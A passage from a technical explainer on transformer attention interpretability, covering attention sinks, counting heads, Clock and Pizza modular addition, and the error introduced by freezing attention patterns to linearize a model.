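Experiments with gates point the same way. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's weighted sum of values by a sigmoid gate computed from the destination token. They compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters:

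| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the head's output, one gate per component | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the head's output, one gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values, before the weighted sum | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the head's output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the head's output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

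Attention sinks nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that could approach zero and depended on the destination token. A gate that could not go below 0.5 could not turn a head off, and it barely changed the sinks. A gate on the values depends on the source token, so it cannot turn a head off for one destination and leave it on for another.

In a gated model, the attention pattern alone no longer shows whether a head is off. To make the head linear, a researcher has to freeze the gate as well as the pattern, because the gate also varies with the destination's vector. In a model like gpt-oss, the weights add up to less than 1, so freezing them fixes both how attention is divided among the real tokens and the share that goes to none of them.

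### Counting and position

Suppose $c$ tokens match a query equally well, and one reference token, such as the beginning marker, has a score lower by $s$ (or higher, if $s$ is negative). If all other tokens have negligible weight, the weight on the reference token is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + c\,e^{s}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = e^{-s}\Big(\frac{1}{w} - 1\Big) .$$

With $s = 0$, the reference token's attention weight is 0.25 with three matching tokens and 0.2 with four. If the reference token has a value of 1 and the matching tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs this weight, and a later MLP layer can compute the number of matches from it.

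Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the programming language RASP in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Its selector width operation returns the number of tokens that match a query. Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, implements this operation with a beginning marker as the reference token and an MLP layer to invert the fraction of attention the marker receives. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) gives a similar construction. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

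Large counts are hard to tell apart because the reference weights for neighboring counts are very close. With $s = 0$, the reference weight is 0.00990 for 100 matches and 0.00980 for 101. Setting $s = -\log 100$ widens the gap, giving weights of 0.5 and 0.4975, but the best choice of $s$ depends on the count. Tokens that do not match also cause errors. If 1,000 of them score 5 below the reference token, together they add as much to the denominator as 6.7 matches with $s = 0$.

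*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) analyzes a counting method in which a token attends to its own copies. The MLP layer that inverts the fraction must grow in proportion to the context length, and the scores must grow with the logarithm of that length. A transformer of fixed size therefore cannot use this method to count accurately in arbitrarily long texts.

Without a reference token or any information about position, softmax attention cannot count. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that attention without positional encodings or a causal mask preserves only the proportions of the different tokens, so it cannot distinguish "10" from "1100". *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) reports that a standard trained encoder failed to learn to count cells of the same color in a grid, and attributes the failure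 to the softmax. If three matching cells each have a weight of 1/3 and a value of 1, the output is 1. Four such cells with weights of 1/4 also give 1. A reference token with a value of 0 would remove this particular obstacle, since the output would be 3/4 for three cells and 4/5 for four.

The same arithmetic can recover a token's position. Under a causal mask, a token $i$ places after the beginning marker can attend to $i + 1$ tokens, including itself and the marker. If the head attends to all of them equally, the marker's weight is $1/(i+1)$, or 0.2 for the fourth token after it. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses this in a hand-built network that also computes the fraction of earlier tokens that satisfy a condition.

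Trained models recover some positional information without positional encodings. One of the small models that Gu and colleagues trained had no encodings, yet 20% of its heads formed a sink on the first token, which requires some way of recognizing it. This does not show that the model computes $1/(i+1)$, because the first token is also the only one that can attend only to itself. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), the first attention layer already separates the first token's vector from those of later tokens.

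Attention does not separate the first token from later ones when a text consists of one token repeated many times, because any weighted average of identical values is that same value. Gu and colleagues prove this for several common positional schemes, and in their tests on repeated tokens, the first-token sink disappeared in the Mistral and LLaMA models. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon* finds that each repeated token attracts about as much attention as a normal sink.

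Freezing the pattern of a counting head removes the whole computation. If a patch turns a non-matching token into a fourth match, the true output falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The frozen output stays at 0.25, because the matching tokens affect the output only through the softmax denominator, which freezing holds fixed. A reader who takes any large weight on the beginning marker as a sign of an inactive head can also misread a counting head, where that weight is the result of the computation.

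### Multiplication

With two sources, a head's output is $v_2 + a_1(v_1 - v_2)$. Both the weight $a_1$ and the difference $v_1 - v_2$ depend on the input, so the head multiplies two quantities that it computes from the text. When the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ are close, $a_1$ is approximately $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(s_1 - s_2)$, and the output contains the product $\tfrac14(s_1 - s_2)(v_1 - v_2)$.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied when networks use this. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, in which numbers wrap around after 58 as hours do after 12. Many of the networks placed the numbers on a circle, where they can be added in at least two ways.

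The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. A network can do this with identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta ,$$

which multiply a number that depends on one input by a number that depends on the other. Attention can supply the multiplication.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°, 0.26 from the center. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. This requires only an average and absolute values, which MLP layers can compute easily. The method doesn't work for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the center, which has no angle. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

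The two algorithms leave different traces in the logits. Let $a$ and $b$ be the inputs, $c$ a candidate answer and $\theta$ the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. Then

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(\theta(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(\theta(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(\theta(a+b-c)\big) .$$

In a Pizza network, the logit of the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were constant on every input. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They also compared a logit's gradients with respect to the two inputs. These gradients should be the same in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network, and their average cosine similarity was 0.99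 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

The researchers then trained many networks with mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn Clock, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher share of ordinary attention. At a width of 1,024, they even obtained a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention after several tries, so a network that can multiply through attention may not do so.

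These results cover only part of what the networks learned, since about two thirds of the one-layer transformers did not arrange the numbers in circles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also questions how different the two groups are, because it finds that the same simple type of neuron describes the first layer well in networks with constant, ordinary or no attention. Zhong and colleagues' measures may therefore exaggerate the difference between the algorithms, but the constant-attention networks still show that the task does not require multiplication through attention.

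Freezing the attention pattern has no effect on a network whose attention is already constant, but in a network that multiplies through attention, it turns one of the two factors into a constant. Suppose a patch raises a weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and the corresponding value from 1 to 3, while the other source has a value of 0. The true output rises from 0.2 to 1.8. With the weight frozen at 0.2, the output rises only to 0.6, a quarter of the true change. Training with constant attention avoids this problem because the other layers can learn to work without the missing factor, while freezing removes the factor after the network has learned to use it.

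## Holding attention patterns fixed to make a transformer linear

Trained language models rarely have constant attention, but researchers can impose it on one input at a time. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment that does this, the "freezing attention patterns trick". The researcher runs the model on a text and records every head's attention pattern, then runs it again on the same text. In the second run, each head uses its recorded pattern instead of computing one from its queries and keys. In a transformer that has only attention layers, and leaving normalization aside, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

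Each token enters this function as a list with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. For a model with a single attention layer, the logit of a candidate next token $c$ at position $i$ is

$$\text{logit}_i(c) = D(t_i, c) + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, M^h(t_j, c) ,$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $h$ runs over the heads. $D$ and $M^h$ are fixed tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. $D$ gives the current token's effect on $c$ without any attention, and $M^h$ gives the effect a source token would have if head $h$ put all its weight on it. Suppose a head gives an earlier "keep" a weight of 0.6, and its table has an entry of 5 for the effect of "keep" on "mind". The head then adds 3 to the logit of "mind". If a researcher replaces "keep" with a word whose entry is 1, the contribution in the frozen model drops to 0.6, whatever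 the rest of the text contains.

The tables are computed from the model's parameters, so researchers can study what a head would move without running the model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the tables' eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, which suggests that the head copies what it attends to. A random table would have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had far more positive ones. They consider this good evidence of copying but not proof, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

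### The tensor formula

Let $x$ be the residual stream written as a table with one row per position. The output of a head on the whole text is

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x .$$

Here $A$ is the attention pattern, with a row for each destination and a column for each source. The tensor product $\otimes$ means that the two matrices act on different sides of $x$. The pattern $A$ mixes the rows of $x$, which moves information between positions. The matrix $W_O W_V$ acts on each row separately, so it changes each position's vector without using any other position. In ordinary matrix notation, the same expression is $A\,x\,(W_O W_V)^\top$.

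Because the two matrices act on different sides of $x$, their order doesn't matter. A head could apply $W_O W_V$ to every vector first and average afterwards, and the result would be the same.

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes that the attention pattern is the only part of the network that acts on the position dimension. Freezing the patterns therefore fixes which tokens receive information from which others, and in what proportions, but the information itself can still vary.

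The formula is linear in $x$ only while $A$ is fixed, because an unfrozen head computes $A$ from $x$ as well.

With more layers, the frozen model is still linear, because applying one linear function after another gives a linear function. Writing $W^h$ for the matrix $W_O W_V$ of head $h$, two attention layers turn the embeddings into

$$\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W^{h_1}\Big)\, x ,$$

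where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves the residual stream as it is, $h_1$ runs over the heads in layer 1 and $h_2$ over those in layer 2. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path from the embeddings to the end of the model. The direct path passes through no heads, and other paths pass through one head or through one in each layer. With 12 heads per layer, there is 1 direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 two-head paths.

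A two-head path has the form $(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W^{h_2}W^{h_1})$, which looks like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV side. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often see heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back.

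### What else a full transformer needs

To make a full transformer linear, a researcher has to fix the normalization denominators and the nonlinear functions in the MLP layers as well as the attention patterns, because all of these depend on the input. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) fixes the denominators and nonlinear functions with stop-gradient operations, which treat a computed quantity as a constant when taking derivatives.

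Normalization is the easier of the two. Subtracting the mean is already linear, and the division scales the whole vector by one number, so it only rescales the paths that pass through it. Elhage and colleagues point out that paths through different layers are scaled by different factors, which makes them hard to compare.

They did not think the same approach could linearize MLP layers, and expected that researchers would have to interpret the neurons instead. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer while keeping few of its own units active. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one active unit on another is linear. Ge and colleagues argue that these units are easier to interpret than the original neurons. However,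 the transcoder doesn't match the MLP perfectly, and the remaining error has no interpretation.

### Where the frozen model is exact

On the recorded input, the frozen model gives exactly the same output as the original, because each constant has the value that the model would have computed anyway. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) checked this on full language models of several families and sizes, holding the softmax, normalization and activation functions constant. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the resulting linear function reproduced the model's predicted output vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit, which is consistent with rounding. The agreement confirms that the researchers froze everything they needed to, but it isn't evidence that the linear function matches the model on other inputs,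 because the algebra guarantees a match only on the recorded one.

The simpler function $x \cdot x$ shows why. Holding one factor fixed at 3 turns it into $3x$. Both functions equal 9 at $x = 3$, but at $x = 4$, $x \cdot x$ is 16 and $3x$ is 12. Their slopes differ even at $x = 3$, where $x \cdot x$ has slope 6 and $3x$ has slope 3.

An attention head with its pattern frozen gives the right output on the recorded input but generally the wrong derivative, because it omits the QK-side term, which captures how the pattern changes with the input. It is therefore generally not the best linear approximation near that input. On any other input, the frozen model's output may differ from the original's unless the original would compute the same patterns or the errors happen to cancel.

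The linear function is also specific to one prompt, because recording the patterns on another text gives different constants. A pattern recorded on ten tokens has no rows or columns for an eleventh, so a researcher comparing prompts has to match their lengths or decide how to fill in the missing entries.

### Splitting a finite change

To see how far a frozen head departs from the original, let $A$ and $V$ be the recorded pattern and values, and let $\Delta A$ and $\Delta V$ be the amounts by which they change on a new input. The identity given earlier for a change in the weighted average of the values then becomes

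$$(A + \Delta A)(V + \Delta V) - AV = A\,\Delta V + \Delta A\,V + \Delta A\,\Delta V .$$

The frozen part, $A\,\Delta V$, is the only part that a model with fixed patterns reproduces. The pattern part, $\Delta A\,V$, is the effect of changing the attention weights with the values held fixed. The joint part, $\Delta A\,\Delta V$, arises only when both change.

In the running example, suppose a patch changes the third token's value from −1 to 1 and its score from 0 to 2:

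| | First token | Second token | Third token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Weight after | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 1 |
| Value before | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Value after | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Frozen part | 0 | 0 | +0.180 | +0.180 |
| Pattern part | −0.243 | 0 | −0.332 | −0.575 |
| Joint part | 0 | 0 | +0.665 | +0.665 |
| Total change | −0.243 | 0 | +0.512 | +0.269 |

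(Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.) The output rises from 0.575 to 0.845. A frozen pattern predicts a rise of 0.180, about two thirds of the true rise. It gets this close mostly by luck, because freezing the pattern leaves out two larger effects, the pattern part and the joint part, which nearly cancel. The pattern part is negative because the extra weight would go to a token whose value was −1. The joint part corrects for the fact that the same patch changes that value to 1.

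Since the joint part depends on both sides of the head, each side's measured contribution depends on the order of the changes. If the researcher changes the values first, the values add 0.180 and the weights add 0.089. If the researcher changes the weights first, the weights subtract 0.575 and the values add 0.845. Both orders give the correct total, but the change in attention raises the output in the first and lowers it in the second. Splitting the joint part equally would give a single answer, but only by convention.

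The joint part matters less when the changes are small, because it is the product of two changes. If the patch made only a tenth of the change, moving the value to −0.8 and the score to 0.2, the three parts would be about +0.018, −0.031 and +0.004. The output would then fall by 0.009, although the full patch raises it. An estimate based on this small change would get the direction of the full effect wrong, even though it includes the pattern part.

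The same problem arises in mediation analysis, which studies causes that act partly through an intermediate variable. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the total effect is not.

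Attention can behave almost the same way. Suppose every token has a value of 0, and a patch gives one token a value of 1 while raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.9. The frozen part is 0.001. The pattern part is zero because moving weight among identical values changes nothing. The joint part is the remaining 0.899 of the total effect of 0.9.

The correspondence is exact if the attention pattern is treated as the intermediate variable. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's four-way split, in which one component is zero when the reference level is the intermediate variable's original value. The other three are the controlled direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, which match the frozen, pattern and joint parts respectively. A frozen-pattern experiment therefore measures a well-defined causal quantity, the effect of a change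 when attention cannot respond to it, and is misleading only if someone reads that quantity as the total effect.

### Measuring paths through several heads

Elhage and colleagues also used frozen patterns to test whether virtual attention heads matter in a two-layer model. They could not simply switch off a two-head path, because the model never computes it separately. Computing every path on its own is impractical in deeper models, since 12 layers of 12 heads already give $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. Their term-importance algorithm avoids this by running the model several times and reusing head outputs from one run in the next:

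1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns imposed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The logits now come from the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The logits now include the direct path and every single-head path.
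4. Repeat the previous step. Each repetition includes paths through one more head.

The researcher records the loss on every run from the second onward. The difference between successive losses is the marginal effect of the paths that the later run adds.

A small example has one position, an embedding of 1, and one head in each of two layers. With their attention patterns frozen, the layer 1 head multiplies its input by 0.5 and the layer 2 head multiplies its input by 0.4. The residual stream should therefore end at $1.5 \times 1.4 = 2.1$, which is the sum of 1 from the direct path, 0.5 and 0.4 from the single-head paths, and 0.2 from the two-head path.

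| Run | Added by layer 1 | Added by layer 2 | Final stream | Saved from layer 1 | Saved from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In run 3, the layer 2 head reads a stream of 1.5 and computes 0.6, but the researcher adds the head's earlier output of 0.4, which it computed from the embedding alone. This keeps the two-head path out of the final stream until run 4. In a two-layer model, run 4 reproduces the original output, so the researcher could use the loss from the first run instead. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of layers, while the number of paths grows exponentially.

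In the two-layer model, the paths through two heads, called virtual heads, had only a small marginal effect on the loss. Elhage and colleagues concluded that analysis should focus mainly on the direct path and the single-head paths. When they divided the single-head paths by layer, the second-layer heads appeared to matter more. They add that virtual heads may well matter more in larger models, which have far more of them.

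This experiment became more useful than the researchers had expected when they found a flaw in their earlier evidence. They had first dismissed virtual heads because a diagram showed no significant sign of second-layer heads moving what first-layer heads had written. A software bug had distorted that diagram, and the corrected version shows somewhat more interaction. The bug affected no other figure, so the result from the repeated runs still stands.

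The marginal effects depend on the order in which the algorithm adds the paths, because the logits are sums over paths but the loss is not linear in the logits. A two-head path might reduce the loss a lot if the model had no single-head paths, but very little once they are present.

#### The paths that the algorithm leaves out

The algorithm covers only one way for heads to interact, in which a later head moves information that an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's values. In Q-composition and K-composition, it enters through the queries or keys and changes where the later head attends. Elhage and colleagues state that freezing the original patterns hides both, and note that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition.

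The omission matters a great deal in this model because several of its second-layer heads are induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts that the same token will come next. This requires information about which token came before each source token. A first-layer head provides it by attending mostly to the previous token and writing information about that token into the residual stream, where the induction heads use it to compute their keys.

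In run 2, the researcher removes the previous-token head's output from the stream, but the induction heads still attend to the right places because their patterns come from run 1. Someone who saw only the results of the later runs might therefore credit the induction heads alone with the prediction and conclude that the previous-token head hardly matters, even though induction in this model depends on it.

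### The argument for freezing, and its limits

The main argument for holding attention patterns fixed is that it splits a hard question into two easier ones: what a head moves from the tokens it attends to, and why it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues justify the split by noting that once a source token's attention weight is set, the token's effect on the head's output depends only on that token. Later attribution tools freeze patterns for the same reason.

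Ge and colleagues illustrated this division in GPT-2 Small with a feature (a direction in activation space) that is active on the second "Web" in the prompt "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM" and raises the logit of "M". With the attention pattern fixed, one early feature for the first "M" accounted for 35.0% of the studied feature's activation, and seven related features accounted for another 33.0%. Most of this contribution passed through a single induction head. With the pattern fixed, they could see what the head copied and from where, but they had to analyze the QK side separately to learn why it attended to the first "M".

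In a model with several layers, a later head's queries and keys depend partly on what earlier heads wrote, so explaining an attention pattern in layer 5 requires knowing what the heads in layers 0 to 4 moved. Ge and colleagues therefore trace an output back through the OV circuits, explain the most important attention scores, trace the features behind those scores through earlier OV circuits, and repeat if necessary. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, consider explaining why models attend where they do to be the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

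Even in a one-layer model, the QK side does not reduce to pairs of tokens, because each attention weight also depends on all the other sources. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model in terms of three tokens: a source, a destination and the next token whose logit changes. As they acknowledge, the entries for these tokens in the OV and QK tables are not enough to determine the source's effect on the logits. If a source has a score of 4 and ten others have scores of 0, its weight is 0.845. Adding one more token with a score of 6 lowers the weight to 0.117. The source's entries in both tables are unchanged, but its effect on the logits falls to about a seventh of what it was.

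## How far a fixed pattern can be trusted in concentrated and diffuse heads

If the new token in the last example had scored 0 instead of 6, the source's weight would have fallen only from 0.845 to 0.832, and a frozen pattern would have been nearly right. The error depends on how far the scores move relative to each other and on how the head originally divided its weight.

### How much weight can move

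The total variation distance between two attention patterns is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. It equals the total weight that passes from tokens that lose weight to tokens that gain it. If no score changes by more than $\varepsilon$, this distance is at most

$$\tanh(\varepsilon/2) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} .$$

To see why, let $P$ be the original combined weight of the tokens that gain weight. The worst case raises all their scores by $\varepsilon$ and lowers all the others by $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the odds $P/(1-P)$ by $e^{2\varepsilon}$. The gain is largest when $P = 1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The new combined weight is then $1-P$, so the gain is $1-2P$, which equals the bound above.

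Only relative score changes matter, so the bound becomes $\tanh(R/4)$, where $R$ is the largest signed score change minus the smallest. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove this for probability distributions in general and show that it is sharp. When a patch changes only one source token, only one score changes, so $R$ is the size of that change.

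The bound on the weights also limits the error in the head's output. If $v'_j$ are the values after the patch, the recomputed output minus the frozen output is $\sum_j \Delta a_j\, v'_j$, which combines the pattern part and the joint part. Since the weight changes sum to zero, this error is at most the total variation distance times the largest distance between any two of the new values. In the earlier patch that raised the third score by 2 and changed the third value from −1 to 1, the new values are 1, 0 and 1. The error bound is therefore $\tanh(0.5) \times 1 \approx 0.462$, and the true error was about 0.09.

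A bound on the change in the attention pattern is useful when a researcher knows only a limit on how much the scores change, for example from the size of a change to the query. A researcher who already has the new scores doesn't need the bound, because recomputing the softmax is trivial.

### The margin of a near-one-hot head

The bound is pessimistic for heads that concentrate their weight. Suppose the top token has weight $1-d$. The worst case lowers its score by $\varepsilon$ and raises every other score by $\varepsilon$, and the top token then loses

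$$\frac{d\,(1-d)\,(e^{2\varepsilon}-1)}{1-d+d\,e^{2\varepsilon}} .$$

For small $d$ and moderate $\varepsilon$, this is roughly $d\,(e^{2\varepsilon}-1)$. With a top weight of 0.99 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the token's weight can fall by at most 0.017, whereas the general bound allows a fall of 0.245.

The margin $m$ is the top score minus the runner-up's score, and it equals $\log(a_1/a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two tokens' recorded weights. The runner-up overtakes the top token when its score gains more than $m$ on the top score. The top token therefore keeps its place if every score moves by less than $m/2$.

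The top weight alone does not determine the margin. If the top weight is 0.99 and one other token holds the remaining 0.01, the margin is $\log 99$, or about 4.6. If 999 tokens share the 0.01 equally, each one's score is about 11.5 below the top score. But if all 999 scores rise by only 4.6 relative to the top score, those tokens together hold half of the total weight. A head's pattern can therefore be much less sensitive to a change in one token's score than to a change that raises all the other scores at once.

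### Three heads compared

The table shows the effect of the same score changes on a near-one-hot head with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, a split head with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and a diffuse head with equal weights on 1,000 tokens. Each entry is the total variation distance between the frozen and recomputed patterns. In the "one rival" columns, a single score rises, which is the runner-up's in the first two heads and any token's in the diffuse head. In the other two columns, every score moves by up to the stated amount in whichever direction makes the distance largest.

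| Head | Entropy | One rival, +0.1 | One rival, +3 | All scores, up to 0.1 | All scores, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-one-hot | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.002 | 0.793 |
| Split | 0.69 | 0.025 | 0.461 | 0.050 | 0.507 |
| Diffuse | 6.91 | 0.0001 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.905 |
| General bound | | 0.025 | 0.635 | 0.050 | 0.905 |

Entropy is a poor guide to how fragile a pattern is. The split head is the most sensitive of the three to a change in a single score, although its entropy is much closer to the near-one-hot head's than to the diffuse head's. Its margin is only 0.04, so the smallest score change in the table reverses the order of its two tokens. This reversal makes little difference to the output, because the weights only go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.485 and 0.515. A reversal matters much more when it moves a lot of weight.

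In the near-one-hot head, little weight moves until the rival's score gets close to the top token's. Raising the rival's score by 2.3, half the margin, increases its weight only from 0.01 to 0.09. A second increase of 2.3 takes it to 0.50, and a third to 0.91. If the two tokens have different values, a frozen pattern is therefore a good approximation for small patches and a bad one for patches that cross the margin. The switch is gradual, since going from 10% to 90% of the weight always takes a relative score change of about 4.4, but it looks abrupt when the changes under study are larger than that.

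The diffuse head has no such threshold. Suppose 500 of its tokens have a value of 1 and 500 have a value of −1, so that the output is 0. If every score changes independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the changes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.003. If the scores of the tokens with a value of 1 all rise by 0.1 and the others all fall by 0.1, the output rises to 0.100, which is about 30 times as far. No single weight changes by more than about 0.0001 in this case, so someone inspecting the weights one at a time would probably miss the change.

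A patch can plausibly change many scores in a coordinated way. When it alters the destination's query by $\Delta q$, the score of source $j$ changes by $\Delta q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the scores of tokens with similar keys change by similar amounts. If those tokens also have similar values, the effects on the output add up.

Single-token patches to a diffuse head have small effects, but a frozen pattern can still misestimate them by a large factor. If all values are 0 and a patch gives one token a value of 1 and raises its score by 3, the output rises to 0.0197, while the frozen pattern predicts 0.001, about a twentieth of that. The same patch to the top token of the near-one-hot head would cause almost no error, because that token already has nearly all the weight. Diffuse heads therefore need more care than their small absolute errors suggest when a researcher is ranking many small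 contributions.

### Heads that rest on a sink

A head with 0.99 of its weight on an attention sink passes most of these tests. Its pattern hardly changes under small patches, and the frozen output's absolute error is small because the sink's value is small. But suppose the sink's value is 0 and the other tokens' average value is 1, so the output is 0.01. If every score except the sink's rises by 0.7, the pattern changes by a total variation distance of only about 0.01, but the output doubles to about 0.02.

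The recorded margin also covers only the tokens in the recorded input, so it can't be used to anticipate a case like the Gemma head and its apostrophe. Suppose a patch replaces a source token that scores 8 below the sink with one that scores 5 above it and has a value of 10. The head then writes about 9.9, but the frozen pattern gives a contribution of only about 0.003.

To find out what such a head does, researchers need inputs on which it attends to content tokens instead of the sink, because a high weight on a sink mostly shows that the input lacked what the head responds to. A high top weight on a content token is at least some evidence of what that is.

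### Hard attention as a limiting case

Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the source with the highest score. A frozen pattern then has no error until the scores change enough to put a different source on top, at which point the head should move that token's value instead. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) justified studying hard attention by citing earlier analyses of trained transformers, which found that attention often concentrated on one or a few positions and that the most important heads clearly did so.

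Hahn proved that a small share of the input can control where every hard-attention head attends. For any share above zero, say 10%, and any sufficiently long input, one can fix that share of the symbols so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others, and this limit does not grow with the input's length. The proof fixes symbols that reach the highest possible scores for the heads in the lowest layer. Symbols that cannot match those scores can no longer attract attention, so each head depends on only a few inputs. The argument then absorbs that layer into the inputs of the next one and repeats. No hard-attention transformer of fixed depth can therefore decide whether an arbitrarily long string contains an even number of 1s, because the answer depends on every symbol.

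In Hahn's construction, a pattern recorded on one input remains correct for every input that differs from the original only in symbols the heads ignore, which is a huge number of inputs. It may fail if even one of the few symbols the heads attend to changes. Testing a frozen pattern on random replacements could therefore greatly overstate its reliability, because most replacements would leave those few symbols unchanged.

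For softmax attention, Hahn proved that replacing one symbol other than the last changes the final layer's vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by the input's length. The last symbol is an exception because it supplies the query at that position and can change every score. The constant depends on the parameters and can be very large, so the result does not rule out near-one-hot heads at practical lengths.

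#### When softmax can imitate hard attention

Hard attention can handle tied scores in several ways. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) divides the weight equally among all tokens with the top score and calls this saturated attention. The name is confusing because a two-way tie gives weights of 0.5, where a softmax is most sensitive. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the clearer name average-hard attention. This attention is one-hot when a single token has the top score and uniform when all scores are equal.

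Yang and colleagues studied how closely softmax can approximate it. They use a temperature $\tau$, a number that divides every score before the softmax, so that halving the temperature doubles the scores. If a single token has the top score and every other token scores at least $\gamma$ less, the weight $d$ that does not go to the top token satisfies

$$d \le (n-1)\,e^{-\gamma/\tau} .$$

A lower temperature reduces this leftover weight but magnifies any error in the scores from earlier layers. Yang and colleagues prove an error bound for one layer with two terms, one proportional to $n\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ and the other to the incoming error divided by $\tau$. They show that softmax can approximate any average-hard transformer if the temperature falls quickly enough as inputs get longer. When the gap shrinks like $1/n^k$, as it does in many published constructions, the scores need to grow by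 a factor of roughly $n^k \log n$. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) gives a similar result, in which the required parameter size grows at most polynomially as the gap shrinks.

Some score patterns avoid the dependence on length. Yang and colleagues prove that if the scores fall by at least $\gamma$ with every step away from the top token, the softmax output differs from the hard-attention output by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest absolute value. Distant tokens then score so low that adding more of them barely changes the output. With $\gamma = 3$ and values of 0 and 1, the error is below 0.2, and an MLP layer can remove it by mapping everything below 1/4 to 0 and everything above 3/4 to 1.

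Rounding of this kind can also remove the error of a frozen pattern. If the frozen output is 0.05 and the recomputed output is 0.20, the MLP layer turns both into 0. When both outputs lie between 1/4 and 3/4, the layer doubles the error, because its slope there is 2. Researchers designed these layers by hand, and a trained MLP may not treat a particular head's output this way, so each case has to be checked.

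#### Whether training leads to hard attention

Training may push heads toward average-hard attention by making their weights larger. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both double while their inputs stay the same, every score and every margin quadruples. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) reports that parameters grow during training and argues that this growth biases transformers toward saturation. A review, *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), reports that the size of T5's parameters grew roughly with the square root of training time, and that some small language models came to match their average-hard versions almost perfectly early in training.

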